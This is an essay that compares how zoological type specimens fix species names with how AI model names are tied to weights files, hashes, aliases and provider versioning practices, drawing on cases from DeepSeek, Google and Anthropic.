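Brzozowski thinks Haber and Witteveen are both looking for the wrong kind of necessity. When a zoologist publishes a type, she lays down a rule that the name applies to the species that includes this specimen. The "must" in "the species must contain its type" is then like the "must" in "a bishop must move diagonally". People can break or renegotiate such a rule, but evidence cannot prove it false. On this view, the garter snakes gave zoologists a reason to change the rule for one name but did not refute anything.

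Brzozowski uses an example from Keith Donnellan to explain how zoologists managed to talk about the coastal snakes while breaking the rule. A guest at a party asks, "Who is the person drinking a martini?" Even if the glass contains water, she has asked about a particular person, and someone can answer her. Similarly, zoologists used a name that meant "the subspecies whose type is the Paris snake" to talk about snakes that did not fit that description, and their colleagues understood them.

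He adds that this reading is more charitable. A 1993 checklist listed *tetrataenia* as threatened and left out *infernalis*. If both names designated the peninsula snake at the time, the compilers implied that the same animal was and was not threatened. If they were instead talking about two different snakes, they were right about both. Witteveen answers by comparing the gap between designation and usage to the distinction between what a speaker's words refer to and what the speaker means to talk about. On this view, the compilers meant something true, but the names they used did not strictly express it.

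### How repeated use can move a name

Devitt keeps the causal theory but denies that the baptism alone fixes what a name refers to. He uses "grounding" for the link between a name and a thing that someone perceives. The baptism is usually the first grounding, but people ground the name again whenever perceiving its bearer prompts them to use it. His example is a kitten called Nana. Her owner grounds the name when she introduces Nana to a visitor, and the visitor grounds it again when he watches the kitten and remarks that "Nana is skittish tonight".

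In most cases all the groundings are in the same thing, and the later ones don't change what the name refers to. If people start to mistake something else for the bearer of the name, some groundings will be in the old bearer and some in the new one, and for a time the name may refer partly to each. If the mistake spreads until nearly all the groundings are in the new thing, the name refers to that instead.

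The standard example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo, misled by a report from Malay sailors, took it for the name of the great island. On Devitt's account, the name now refers to the island because people have grounded it there for centuries. If only the original baptism counted, everyone who calls the island Madagascar today would, absurdly, be wrong.

He thinks the same thing happened to *infernalis*. For decades zoologists looked at coastal snakes and called them by that name, and the groundings in the Paris snake were negligible by comparison. So by 1990 the name already referred to the coastal snakes. The Paris snake was the type specimen of *infernalis* but was not itself an *infernalis*, and the attempt to fix the name with a type had failed.

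One reviewer of Devitt's paper objected that the code exists partly to forbid multiple groundings, so only the designation of a type should count. Devitt replied that people do not always follow the conventions they agree on, citing the Geneva Conventions. The code can influence how zoologists use a name, but in his view their use determines which animal the name refers to.

He also argues that philosophers should ask taxonomists, who know about snakes, whether a snake is an *infernalis*, and then test their theory of reference against the answer rather than use the theory to decide. He observes that the taxonomists in the dispute argued only about what to call each subspecies in future. None of them suggested that the coastal snakes had never been *infernalis*.

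This evidence is weaker than Devitt makes it sound. Boundy and Rossman, who re-examined the Paris snake, wrote that it fell outside the range and definition of *infernalis* "as currently recognized". That wording is natural for someone who distinguishes what people call *infernalis* from what the name validly designates. Boundy and Rossman also needed a way to refer to the coastal snakes while discussing what to call them, and the current name was the obvious choice.

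The name *infernalis* also differs from "Madagascar". Geographers who learn about Marco Polo's mistake keep using the name for the island, whereas zoologists who learn that a type belongs to another species usually change how they use the name, as they did in the 1950s when Fox moved *tetrataenia* to the San Francisco Peninsula. These zoologists were evidently trying to use the name as the code requires, and they regard their earlier use as a mistake. Witteveen's account seems better for people who defer to the code in this way. Devitt's seems better for the many others, such as gardeners, fishers and legislators, who use a species name without having heard of its type.

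### When the Commission replaces a type, or refuses to

If names follow their types, a ruling that replaces a type refutes Hull's claim that reference cannot change. LaPorte's and Witteveen's claim still holds if it is restated for a particular time, so that whatever species bears a name at that time must contain the specimen that is then the name's type. Likewise, LaPorte can be certain about Rover only while Rover remains the type.

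Haber's conclusion may still be true, but the ruling is not evidence for it, because the commissioners decided only which names to use. The ruling is consistent with Brzozowski's account, because the Commission can change a rule that it administers. It is also consistent with Devitt's, though on his account the Commission merely made the official meaning of *infernalis* match the meaning the name already had.

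The accounts differ more visibly when the Commission refuses. Witteveen describes the case of the marron, a freshwater crayfish that people farm and fish for. In 2002 taxonomists concluded that two supposed subspecies were separate species. One lives only in the upper Margaret River in Western Australia, while the other is widespread in Australia and has populations in Chile, China, South Africa and the United States. The holotype of *Cherax tenuimanus* had come from the Margaret River in 1911, so the river species kept that name and the widespread one became *Cherax cainii*.

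Recreational fishers, scientists and the aquaculture industry were used to calling the widespread marron *tenuimanus*. Researchers at the state's fisheries department therefore asked the Commission to give the name a type from the widespread species. The Commission refused in 2008. One member who voted against the request thought the change was "simply a matter of getting used to".

A crayfish farmer in Chile might write in 2009 that his *tenuimanus* are growing well. Witteveen's account implies that he has used the name of a species he does not farm, although everyone knows which animals he means. Devitt's account implies that he and his colleagues still refer to the animals in their ponds, because those are the animals they have observed and called *tenuimanus*. The disagreement will fade if they all adopt the new name.

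Witteveen uses the refusal against Bokulich, who had sided with Haber and argued that prevailing usage is an independent standard by which scientists can judge that a type belongs to the wrong species. Witteveen replies that if usage could overrule a type by itself, the researchers should have won. The case shows that usage lacks that authority under the code, but it does not refute Devitt, who makes no claim about what the code permits and would say that a committee can refuse to recognise a change of reference that has already taken place.

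### The metre and the kilogram

From 1889 to 1960 the definition of the metre depended on a platinum-iridium bar at Sèvres, near Paris. Kripke used a standard metre stick to illustrate how an object can fix the reference of a term. Someone who introduces "one metre" as the length of the stick at a certain moment can know, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But the stick could have had a different length then, since heat would have made it longer. LaPorte's claim about Rover has the same form.

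Witteveen follows the philosopher Eric Loomis in rejecting Kripke's conclusion. He argues that a heated stick would still have been exactly one metre long, because it would still have been the standard. The official definition of the metre partly avoids this dispute. As Bokulich reports, it referred to the length of the bar at the temperature of melting ice, so a warm bar in Sèvres would have been longer than a metre. The dispute would still arise if the bar had stretched permanently.

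Something similar did happen to the kilogram, which was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder until 2019. In 1989, measurement specialists compared the cylinder with its copies and found that their masses had drifted apart by about half a microgram a year, probably because the cylinder was getting lighter. Bokulich concludes that the cylinder no longer weighed exactly one kilogram, and that types in general can fail to be examples of what they define. She points out that if the cylinder had kept losing mass while scientists insisted that it weighed one kilogram, doctors would eventually have had to adjust drug doses.

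Witteveen denies that the cylinder ever failed to weigh a kilogram while it was the standard. It was materially unstable, but the meaning of "one kilogram" stayed tied to it, and metrologists replaced it because they wanted a standard they could reproduce more accurately. The official wording supports him, since the international bureau in charge of the units stated that the cylinder's mass "is always 1 kilogram exactly". Bokulich's point about doses is a good reason to replace an unstable standard, but it does not show that the standard was wrong by its own definition.

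A type specimen also does less than the metre bar did. People could find out whether a rod was a metre long by comparing it with the bar through copies, but they can't settle whether an animal belongs to a species just by comparing it with the type, which need not be typical. Witteveen therefore calls types "naming standards" and the metre bar a "definition standard". A stored set of model weights could be a definition standard, since an engineer can check whether another file is identical to it.

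### The case of X-1

Suppose that on 1 March a lab publishes a notice saying that "X-1" names a set of weights, A. The lab's staff have been using that name for A for weeks, and they publish a safety report based on tests of A. An engineer then loads a different set, B, onto the servers by mistake. For a year, everyone who asks for X-1 gets B. Users complain that X-1 is bad at arithmetic, and a researcher reports that it solved 71 out of 100 problems. The following March, an auditor discovers the mistake.

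None of the philosophers above discusses AI models, so the table extends their accounts to a case they did not have in mind.

| Account | What "X-1" means at launch | After a year | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | A | A | A, permanently |
| LaPorte | A | A | A, as long as A is the reference artifact |
| Haber | A by default | Unclear, because it may depend on a later decision | A by default, or B if users successfully ask to keep their usage |
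| Witteveen | A | A, although users mean B | A, until someone with the authority to do so changes the reference artifact |
| Brzozowski | A, by the lab's rule | A by the rule, but people use the name to talk about B | A, unless the lab and its users renegotiate the rule |
| Devitt | A | B | B, until usage changes |

Devitt's answer for the launch holds only briefly. When the first user receives a reply from B and remarks on how X-1 answered, that use grounds the name in B. This assumes that reading a model's output counts as perceiving the model, which is less obvious than with a kitten. For a while the name refers partly to each set of weights. By the end of the year, a few employees have used it for A and perhaps millions of people have used it for B, but the reference did not move on any particular day.

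Witteveen's answer depends on whether anyone recognises the lab's notice as authoritative. Witteveen and Müller-Wille argue that the errors a taxonomist can make depend on the institutions and conventions of the time. The lab has no code of nomenclature to give its notice authority. If customers' contracts and researchers' papers refer to the notice, there is a good case that "X-1" means A and that users were mistaken. If hardly anyone has read it, Devitt's answer is more plausible.

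The remedy also becomes less obvious over time. On 2 March the engineer could have loaded A and apologised, and nobody would have thought that X-1 had changed. A year later, the same step would give users a model they had never tried under a name they knew well. If the lab instead keeps B on the servers and rewrites its notice, it changes what "X-1" means on Witteveen's account. On Devitt's, the meaning has already changed through use, and the lab is only acknowledging it.

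The old documents will remain whether the name follows its specimen or the way people use it. The researcher's score describes B and the safety report describes A, yet both use the name X-1. Someone who reads them together will conclude that the model that solved 71 problems also passed the safety tests, which nobody has shown. The lab has to state which weights each document describes, because choosing a single meaning for the name will not prevent this mistake.

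## What could serve as the type specimen of a model version?

In the X-1 example, the lab tied its model's name to a set of weights. It could instead have chosen the weights together with the other files needed to run them, the whole system its customers use, or a record of how the model behaves. The choice determines which changes would turn X-1 into a different model, and who could check for those changes.

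### Four candidates

Weights are the obvious choice. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, studied how people name models on Hugging Face and built a tool to find misleading names. It uses the weights file, which they call "the incontrovertible fact" beneath a model's name, because publishers often type in the name and documentation by hand. If the weights are the reference artifact, further training or rounding the numbers to save memory breaks the match, but a new system prompt or a stricter filter does not. Anyone can inspect DeepSeek's published weights, but only Anthropic and those it trusts with the files can inspect Claude's.

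The second candidate is a bundle of the weights file and the other files needed to run it. These are a configuration file, which states how to arrange the weights into layers; a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number; and, for a chat model, the chat template. A copy with any of its files edited no longer matches the specimen. The people who can inspect the bundle are generally those who can inspect the weights.

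Model publishers disagree about how much the smaller files matter. According to Jiang and colleagues, Meta gave its translation model NLLB a new name because it had a new tokenizer, whereas most publishers on Hugging Face name a model after its architecture. *PTM Naming*, a blog post by one of the researchers, points out that NLLB's own metadata gives the architecture as "m2m". When the team asked 108 Hugging Face users which changes call for a new model type in the name, 29% chose a modified tokenizer. The most popular answer, a modified training regime, got only 40%. Keeping the tokenizer with the weights still makes sense, because if an engineer swaps it for another, the numbers the model receives stand for different pieces of text and the model usually produces nonsense.

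Customers deal with the served system, so one could argue that the name should refer to that. Any change to any part of it would then break the match, and a provider that adjusted a filter weekly would need a new name every week. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) also counts search tools and the amount of computation allowed for an answer among the parts a provider can change. Only the provider can inspect the served system from the inside. It would also be very hard to store, because it runs on many machines, may search a web that changes by the hour, and in some products adapts to each user's past conversations, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) mentions.

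In principle, anyone with an account could check a model against a record of behaviour. A researcher would send the original model a few thousand fixed questions, repeat each one because the answers vary, and store the results. A later model would match if its answers fell within an agreed margin of the stored ones. Any change that shifted the answers far enough would break the match, whether the provider had altered the weights, the template or a filter. But a model with quite different weights might also pass, particularly if somebody had trained it on the stored answers, and it might behave differently on questions outside the record. Linnaeus's scale counts for *sirtalis* had the same weakness, since they could not distinguish two snakes with the same counts.

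The bundle seems the best of the four candidates to serve as the type specimen for a snapshot name. It is roughly the smallest thing that can produce an answer, and an engineer can store it unchanged. The other candidates are useful as supporting records. A provider could publish a behavioural profile and a dated log of changes to the served system alongside the bundle, just as zoologists publish a description alongside a type.

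### Copies and members

A holotype is one animal from a population whose members differ. Nobody could tell from the snake in Paris alone how much another snake could differ from it and still be an *infernalis*. If the museum lost the Paris snake, no other snake would be the same specimen.

Neither point applies to a snapshot, because the reference artifact is the content of the files, and every exact copy of the weights is equally the reference. Engineers already treat copies as interchangeable. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system for moving weights between machines during training, in which each training step produces a new numbered version. A version consists of one or more full copies, called replicas, each of which may be split across several machines. Once a group of machines has fetched a version, others can fetch it from them. Nobody needs to know which replica came first, and if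 the original disk were destroyed, any surviving replica would do.

A snapshot name also doesn't require anyone to decide which differences from the reference matter, because it allows none. An engineer only has to check whether a file is identical to the reference, and unlike a comparison with the metre bar, this check has no measurement error.

Model family names are closer to the zoological case, since the models in a family differ from one another. If "GPT-6" referred only to files identical to one snapshot, it would exclude every other GPT-6 model. Zoologists tie the name of a genus to one of its species, the type species, whose own name is tied to a specimen. A company could similarly declare one snapshot the type of a family. This would not determine which models belong to the family, but if the company later split the family into two product lines, the line that included the type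 would keep the name.

Such a rule might be more useful for open models, which other people modify and republish. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, traced 52,227 language models to 299 base models, such as Llama and BERT. They identified each model's base mainly from the architecture field in its configuration file, so a model trained from scratch to the same design would count as a descendant. Anyone defining "a Llama model" would have to decide whether the term covers models that descend from Llama or models that share its design.

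### Living cultures and genome sequences

Bacteria make a better comparison than snakes, because a bacterial type can reproduce. Under the International Code of Nomenclature of Prokaryotes, which covers bacteria and archaea, the type of a new species is a living strain. Authors must show that they have deposited it in two public culture collections in different countries, according to *Validation list no. 231* (Oren and Göker, 2026). A microbiologist elsewhere can then order a subculture and work with the same organism, apart from any mutations. Britain's National Collection of Type Cultures holds about 6,000 strains, of which roughly 1,000 are types, and supplies its strains worldwide as reference material, according to *Notification of bacterial strains made available by the UK National Collection*.

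Many bacteria have never grown in a laboratory, however, so this rule leaves them without permanent names. In 2020 a group of microbiologists proposed accepting DNA sequences as types. The committee in charge of the code refused, according to *SeqCode in the golden age of prokaryotic systematics*, and supporters wrote their own code. Hedlund, Chuvochina and colleagues (2022), in *SeqCode*, presented it as a code for species known from sequence data. The new code has a start date of 1 January 2022 and uses a genome sequence as the type of a species. Priority applies across the two codes, so each species should have only one name, as *Why and how to use the SeqCode* describes.

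The case for requiring cultures appears in the July 2020 minutes of the *International Committee on Systematics of Prokaryotes Subcommittee on the Taxonomy of Rhizobia*, a group of bacteria that includes many partners of beans and peas. The minutes state that "taxonomy exists to inform biology" and argue that microbiologists need the organism itself to study what it does. Some of the people who wrote the SeqCode partly agree. In *Request for public discussion and ballot to add rules on paratypes*, Whitman, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2026) grant that a sequence identifies a species unambiguously, but say researchers often have to examine cultures to understand the species' properties. They propose rules for paratypes, which in zoology are additional specimens that an author lists alongside the holotype.

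Model weights avoid this dilemma. An engineer can copy them exactly, as a biologist can copy a sequence, and run them to see what they do, as a biologist can grow a culture.

Some bacteria, like a weights file, can do nothing alone. *Nanosynbacter lyticus* is a tiny bacterium that can live only on another one. A sample went to an American collection in 2023 together with its host, and officials granted an exception to the rule about two collections, according to *Nanosynbacter lyticus gen. nov., sp. nov., an ultrasmall, obligate epibiont bacterium*. The name belongs only to the smaller partner, although the culture contains both. The code explicitly allows authors to name one member of an unambiguous mixed culture, as *Minisyncoccus archaeiphilus gen. nov., sp. nov., a mesophilic, obligate parasitic bacterium* explains in describing another parasite.

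A provider could use the same arrangement by depositing the full bundle but declaring that the name applies only to the weights. The model would then keep its name if the chat template were corrected, just as *Nanosynbacter lyticus* would keep its name on a new host. If the name applied to the whole bundle, correcting the template would create a new version. Either convention would work as long as the provider states which one it uses.

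### What a content hash can check

A content hash lets people compare files without sending them to each other. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file contains one sentence or 511 gigabytes of weights. The same file always produces the same hash, and in practice changing a single bit produces a completely different one.

Take an absurdly small model with four weights, which its maker stores in one file at 16-bit precision:

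0.7109375, 0.703125, −0.25, 1.5

An engineer first re-splits the model, putting two weights in each of two files. Neither new file has the old hash. But if she puts the four numbers back in order and hashes them in an agreed format, she gets the same result as before. The model's answers should not change, because it does the same arithmetic with the same numbers.

Next she converts the original to 8-bit precision, which halves its size. One common 8-bit format has no value between 0.6875 and 0.75, so the first two weights both become 0.6875. Every hash changes, and nobody can recover the original from the new file because those two weights are now equal. In practice, engineers usually rescale the weights first, which reduces the error.

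Finally, she returns to the original and fine-tunes it slightly, which raises the first weight by one step, to 0.71484375. Every hash changes again.

| What the engineer does | Hash of the weights file | Hash of the weights in a fixed order | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an exact copy | Same | Same | Nothing |
| Re-splits the file | Different | Same | Nothing |
| Converts to 8 bits | Different | Different | Often little, sometimes worse answers |
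| Fine-tunes slightly | Different | Different | Anything from nothing to a change of character |
| Edits only the chat template | Same | Same | Possibly longer, shorter or worse answers |

The hashes do not show how much a change matters. Rounding moved the first weight about six times as far as fine-tuning did, but in a real model the rounding might be harmless and the fine-tuning might stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Re-splitting the files changes their hashes without changing the model. A new template may change the model's answers without changing the hashes of the weights, so anyone who chooses the bundle as the reference artifact has to hash the template too.

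A signed manifest, which lists the model's name, the date, and the hash of each file in the bundle, deals with some of these problems. The company can add a hash of the weights in a fixed order, so that re-splitting the files doesn't cause a false alarm, and the hashes of any 8-bit conversions it is willing to call by the same name. It then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from the company and that nobody has altered it since.

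If the lab in the X-1 example had signed a manifest listing the hashes of weights A, its engineers could have hashed the files on the servers on 1 March and found B at once. The manifest would not have helped if somebody had listed B's hashes by mistake, because a signature shows who issued a list, not whether the list is correct. Customers could not have used the manifest by themselves, because they receive text and cannot hash files on the lab's servers. They would have needed behavioural tests or evidence from the hardware.

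Which conversions may share the name is also a matter of judgement. A company that lists an 8-bit version under the name "X-1" has judged the difference too small to matter, much as a zoologist judges that two birds belong to one species.

At least one hosting company already builds hashes into its model names. Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate, which runs other people's models, identifies each deployment by a content hash and lets callers keep using an older version by quoting its hash. They found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts and nine model developers they examined. A researcher who records the hash when she tests a model can request the same version later, but she still relies on Replicate to run it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate the case when they say she can verify that the served artifact is identical, bit for bit. Replicate also does not disclose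 the precision of the models it serves, so a caller can specify a version by its hash without knowing its precision. Even so, a caller who quotes a hash cannot receive a newer model merely because somebody has moved an alias.

### Names and files on Hugging Face

Most model publishers are not this careful. Jiang and colleagues emailed 2,213 Hugging Face users to ask what they want in a model's name, and used GPT-4 to identify the parts of 14,296 names, all from models with more than 50 downloads. Of the 108 users who gave usable answers, 48% wanted the name to include a version, but only 11% of the names did. The survey is a rough guide to opinion because only about one in twenty people responded. The count of names is more reliable, since GPT-4 identified versions almost perfectly in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand.

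The tool DARA predicts what kind of model a file contains from the model's layers and connections. It identified the broad type correctly in 94% of cases according to the DARA paper's abstract and 99% according to its results section, but it identified the task a model performs in only 76%. A tool like this could detect that a file named after BERT contains something else. It could not have distinguished DeepSeek's September weights from the October ones, because the two have the same architecture, but a hash would have.

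Ajibode and colleagues examined the names and file histories of 52,227 models taken from Hugging Face in March 2024. In a sample of 384 names, they found 148 naming patterns. Across the full set, only 3,471 names (6.64%) included a version. This is probably an underestimate, because their script looked for a "v" followed by a number and would have missed a name like "vicuna-7b-1.1".

They also used hashes to detect changes to the weights files and found 524,419 of them, about 41% of all the file changes in the collection. They divided the 3,471 names by this number and concluded that names reflect only 0.66% of changes to weights. The calculation is crude, because one update to a model stored in thirty files may count as thirty changes, and re-splitting a file would presumably count even if no weight had changed. But the models whose weights files changed averaged 12 changes each, and it's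 hard to believe that all of these were harmless.

Users could learn little from version numbers even when publishers supplied them. Software developers often follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which they change the first number when an update may break other programs and the second when it should not. Ajibode and colleagues sorted the changes between successive model versions into nine categories and found no statistically significant difference between updates that changed the first number and those that changed the second. They suspect that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

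In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) later studied 325 families of models, with 904 variants, whose publishers keep training code on GitHub, a site for developing software, and the finished models on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never appeared. The researchers compared the timing of changes without tracing individual ones, so the average does not show that any particular model was out of date. They recommend, among other things, that publishers link each set of weights to the exact version of the code used to produce it.

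### Who keeps the old weights

A hash can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can use it to rebuild the model once every copy of the file is lost. Zoologists guard against a similar loss by requiring that a neotype belong to a scientific or educational institution that preserves its types and makes them accessible for study. The rules for fungi recommend that authors deposit living cultures in at least two collections whenever practicable, according to *Nomenclatural issues concerning cultured yeasts and other fungi*.

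In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, but it does not offer outsiders any way to inspect them. Its reasons include future research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that the models' own preferences matter, but not fixing the reference of names. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete weights, and says that the company will try to find a way to preserve them if it ceases to exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had objected that the original promise made the models' survival depend on the company's. He suggested committing to a successor who would look after any weights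 that were not yet safe to release.

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail, and the company acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. A researcher who doubts a published result about Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't repeat the test through Anthropic's service. The weights presumably still exist, and Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point.

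Claude Opus 3 is an exception because Anthropic still offers it to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request, after retiring it in January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. Even with Opus 3, outsiders can query the model but cannot examine its weights.

Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o have asked for more than this. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it available to programmers for the time being. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, the earliest snapshot, from May 2024, was then due to be withdrawn on 23 October. The report describes a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI adopt an archiving policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights. He did not want the training data or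 methods, and compared his request to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked only whether the company keeps or deletes the weights of such models.

Anyone with enough storage can keep a copy of an open model. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, describes a volunteer archive whose members store open models on their own computers and share them through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users. Members concentrate on the models most at risk of disappearing, and newcomers have to apply for access. The archive is closer to a culture collection than anything the closed providers offer, but no institution backs it. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that they will remain available or unchanged, since a publisher can update or withdraw them, as *How Open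 Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* warns.

A company that wants to keep its weights secret could still publish their hashes when it releases a model. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the weights, and outsiders could not check them at first, but publishing them would commit the company to one set of files. If the company later gave files to an archive, or had to show them to a court, anyone with access could check whether they matched the published hashes.

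## Do providers keep a model name tied to one artifact?

Without published hashes, customers have to trust a provider to keep whatever promises it makes about a model name. Some providers promise much more than others.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a survey of these promises, the Silent Updates Scorecard. It has 29 questions about how a provider versions, documents and retires its models, such as whether customers can request an exact version and whether developers hear about changes. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run models from several developers, on four further questions.

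| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that stays with one snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider trace a response to the safety tests of the model that produced it | 0 |

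Four of the nine companies therefore put a date or version number in their model names without documenting that each name will stay with one snapshot. A customer who sees a date may assume the company has promised this when it has not.

A company can publish detailed test results without identifying the exact artifact it tested. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, a report on the model and its safety tests, gives scores for several variants under names such as `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Programmers, however, request snapshots with names like `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and OpenAI did not state which snapshot had produced the scores. An auditor who wanted to repeat the tests would have had to guess which snapshot to use.

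Anthropic partly identifies the snapshots it tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it says it ran its evaluations on the final released version. For some dangerous capabilities, though, it reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some with their safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model could do, but it means some of the reported scores may not come from the released model.

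The zero in the last row reflects a strict test. A response normally includes the model's name, but the provider supplies that name itself. To pass, a company would have to publish a way to check it, and none of the nine did. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the obstacle isn't technical, citing Replicate's content hashes, but customers have to take those hashes on trust too. A fairer conclusion is that companies could easily name the snapshots they test, but would find it harder to prove what runs on their servers.

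No provider tied its usage policy to particular model versions either. This seems a much smaller fault, because a usage policy covers what customers may do with a service, and a company can reasonably want one set of rules for all its models.

The scores rest on public documents and ordinary access to the services, so a low score means that a company disclosed little and is not evidence that it changed a model in secret. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. For each question on which every company scored zero, the researchers searched archived pages and programming guides for a counterexample, which makes those zeros more convincing than the totals. The totals combine items as different as notice periods and random seeds, and the ranking depends on how points are counted. OpenAI comes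 first with 23 points out of 37, but Cohere's 22 points are a slightly larger share of the 35 available to a company without a chatbot. The paper also gives two different figures, four and three, for the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of individual versions.

The survey is already out of date in places, because the researchers consulted much of the documentation in May 2026. They found that none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a service for programmers disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. DeepSeek seems to have disclosed this in October, when it announced that its app and website had moved to the snapshot DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017.

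### An alias that moved ten times

DeepSeek deliberately pointed the alias `deepseek-chat` to new models over time. It recorded ten releases under that name in about nineteen months, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025, and callers never had to change their software. DeepSeek reported that the release of 24 March 2025 raised the score on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. A February judgement that `deepseek-chat` was weak at mathematics would therefore have been wrong by April.

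Sometimes two names led to the same model. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models in September 2024 and let customers reach the result through either `deepseek-chat` or `deepseek-coder`. In January 2025, `deepseek-reasoner` was a separate model, R1. From August 2025, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` were two modes of a single model, V3.1, with `deepseek-reasoner` being the mode that worked through a problem before answering.

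DeepSeek announced these moves in a public change log. A researcher who tested `deepseek-chat` on 25 September 2025 and wrote down the date can work out from the log that she tested V3.1-Terminus. If she wrote only "September 2025", she could have tested any of three releases, because DeepSeek moved the alias on the 22nd and again on the 29th. However, this method works only if the log is correct. In the entry for R1, DeepSeek told customers that they could call V3 by asking for `deepseek-reasoner`, evidently meaning R1.

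In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to V4 Flash with the reasoning mode off, and its *Models & Pricing* gave 24 July 2026, at 15:59 UTC, as the withdrawal time. The price list that DeepSeek published for the V4 models later that summer omitted the name. The list gave the exact version behind each current name, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 for `deepseek-v4-flash`. With a list like this, a customer can use an alias and still record which snapshot it pointed to that day.

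### A dated name that Google redirected

The name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` looks much more like the name of a snapshot than `deepseek-chat` does. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as a free experimental version, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, and added the paid preview on 4 April. On 6 May it released a newer preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and announced that the name of the March preview would automatically point to it.

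*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), Google's announcement of the new model, presented the redirect as a convenience. Customers needed to take "no action" to get the improved version at the same price. Customers who preferred the March version could no longer get it from that service under the paid preview's name.

Many developers called this a silent redirect, but it didn't meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition because Google had publicly linked the change to a named version and a date. The notice was still easy to miss, since Google published it on the day of the change, near the end of a post about coding. The programmer Simon Willison rushed out an update to his software so that people could request the new model by name, then learned at the end of the post that the update was unnecessary.

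Google's servers did report the substitution. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer wrote that he had requested the March preview and received a response whose `modelVersion` field named the May one. He thought this was an error and spent hours looking for a fault in his own code. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, another customer had received an email from Google saying that the May preview would be withdrawn. The customer asked what would happen to the March preview, adding, "We're using it." Another user replied that the March preview had been gone for weeks.

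The redirect did not apply everywhere. On 7 May a user reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the free experimental name still returned the March model. The user based this on the `modelVersion` field and the quality of the results. Google soon paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand, which also ended access to the March model through that name.

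Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, was another exception. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer's forum post, compares the text, token counts and token probabilities returned under the different model names there, with the random seed fixed and the temperature set to zero to minimise variation. On Vertex, the two March names gave identical results, while the May name gave different ones. The post doesn't include its data, but the pattern is consistent with Vertex still serving the March weights. For a time in May 2025, then, Google served two different models under the same dated name, depending on which service the customer called.

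The change mattered because the newer model was worse at some tasks. One developer in the thread pointed to a public test of how well models recall long fiction, in which the March model had scored 90% on texts of about 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the chart showed nearly the same results for the March preview as for the May one, while the experimental March version kept its higher score. If he was right about the cause, the testers had unknowingly published the May model's results under the March model's name. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a news report from June, quotes Kilpatrick saying the next version "closes [the] gap on 03-25 regressions", so Google accepted that performance had dropped in some areas since the March model.

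In its defence, Google had labelled the model a "preview", warning customers that it was unfinished. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a thread started by developers whose app had stopped handling sensitive material, even a critic who condemned the redirect conceded that Google's policy on previews technically allowed it. The label helps justify withdrawing or changing a preview, but it is a weaker reason for giving the May model a name that ended in the March date, since Google could have made requests for the old name fail.

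Failed requests also cause problems, because an app that depends on the model stops working at once. An app whose requests are redirected to another model keeps running and may get better, so the maker of a customer-service chatbot might well prefer the redirect. A researcher repeating an experiment would be better off with an error message, because she would know that the model was no longer available.

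Google replied in the forum thread after eight days and promised to take the complaints about dated versions into account. On 26 June 2025 it redirected the March and May preview names to the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheduled both names for withdrawal on 2 December. By 2 December the name of the paid March preview had existed for 242 days. In the service where most of the complaints arose, it had led to the March model for only the first 32.

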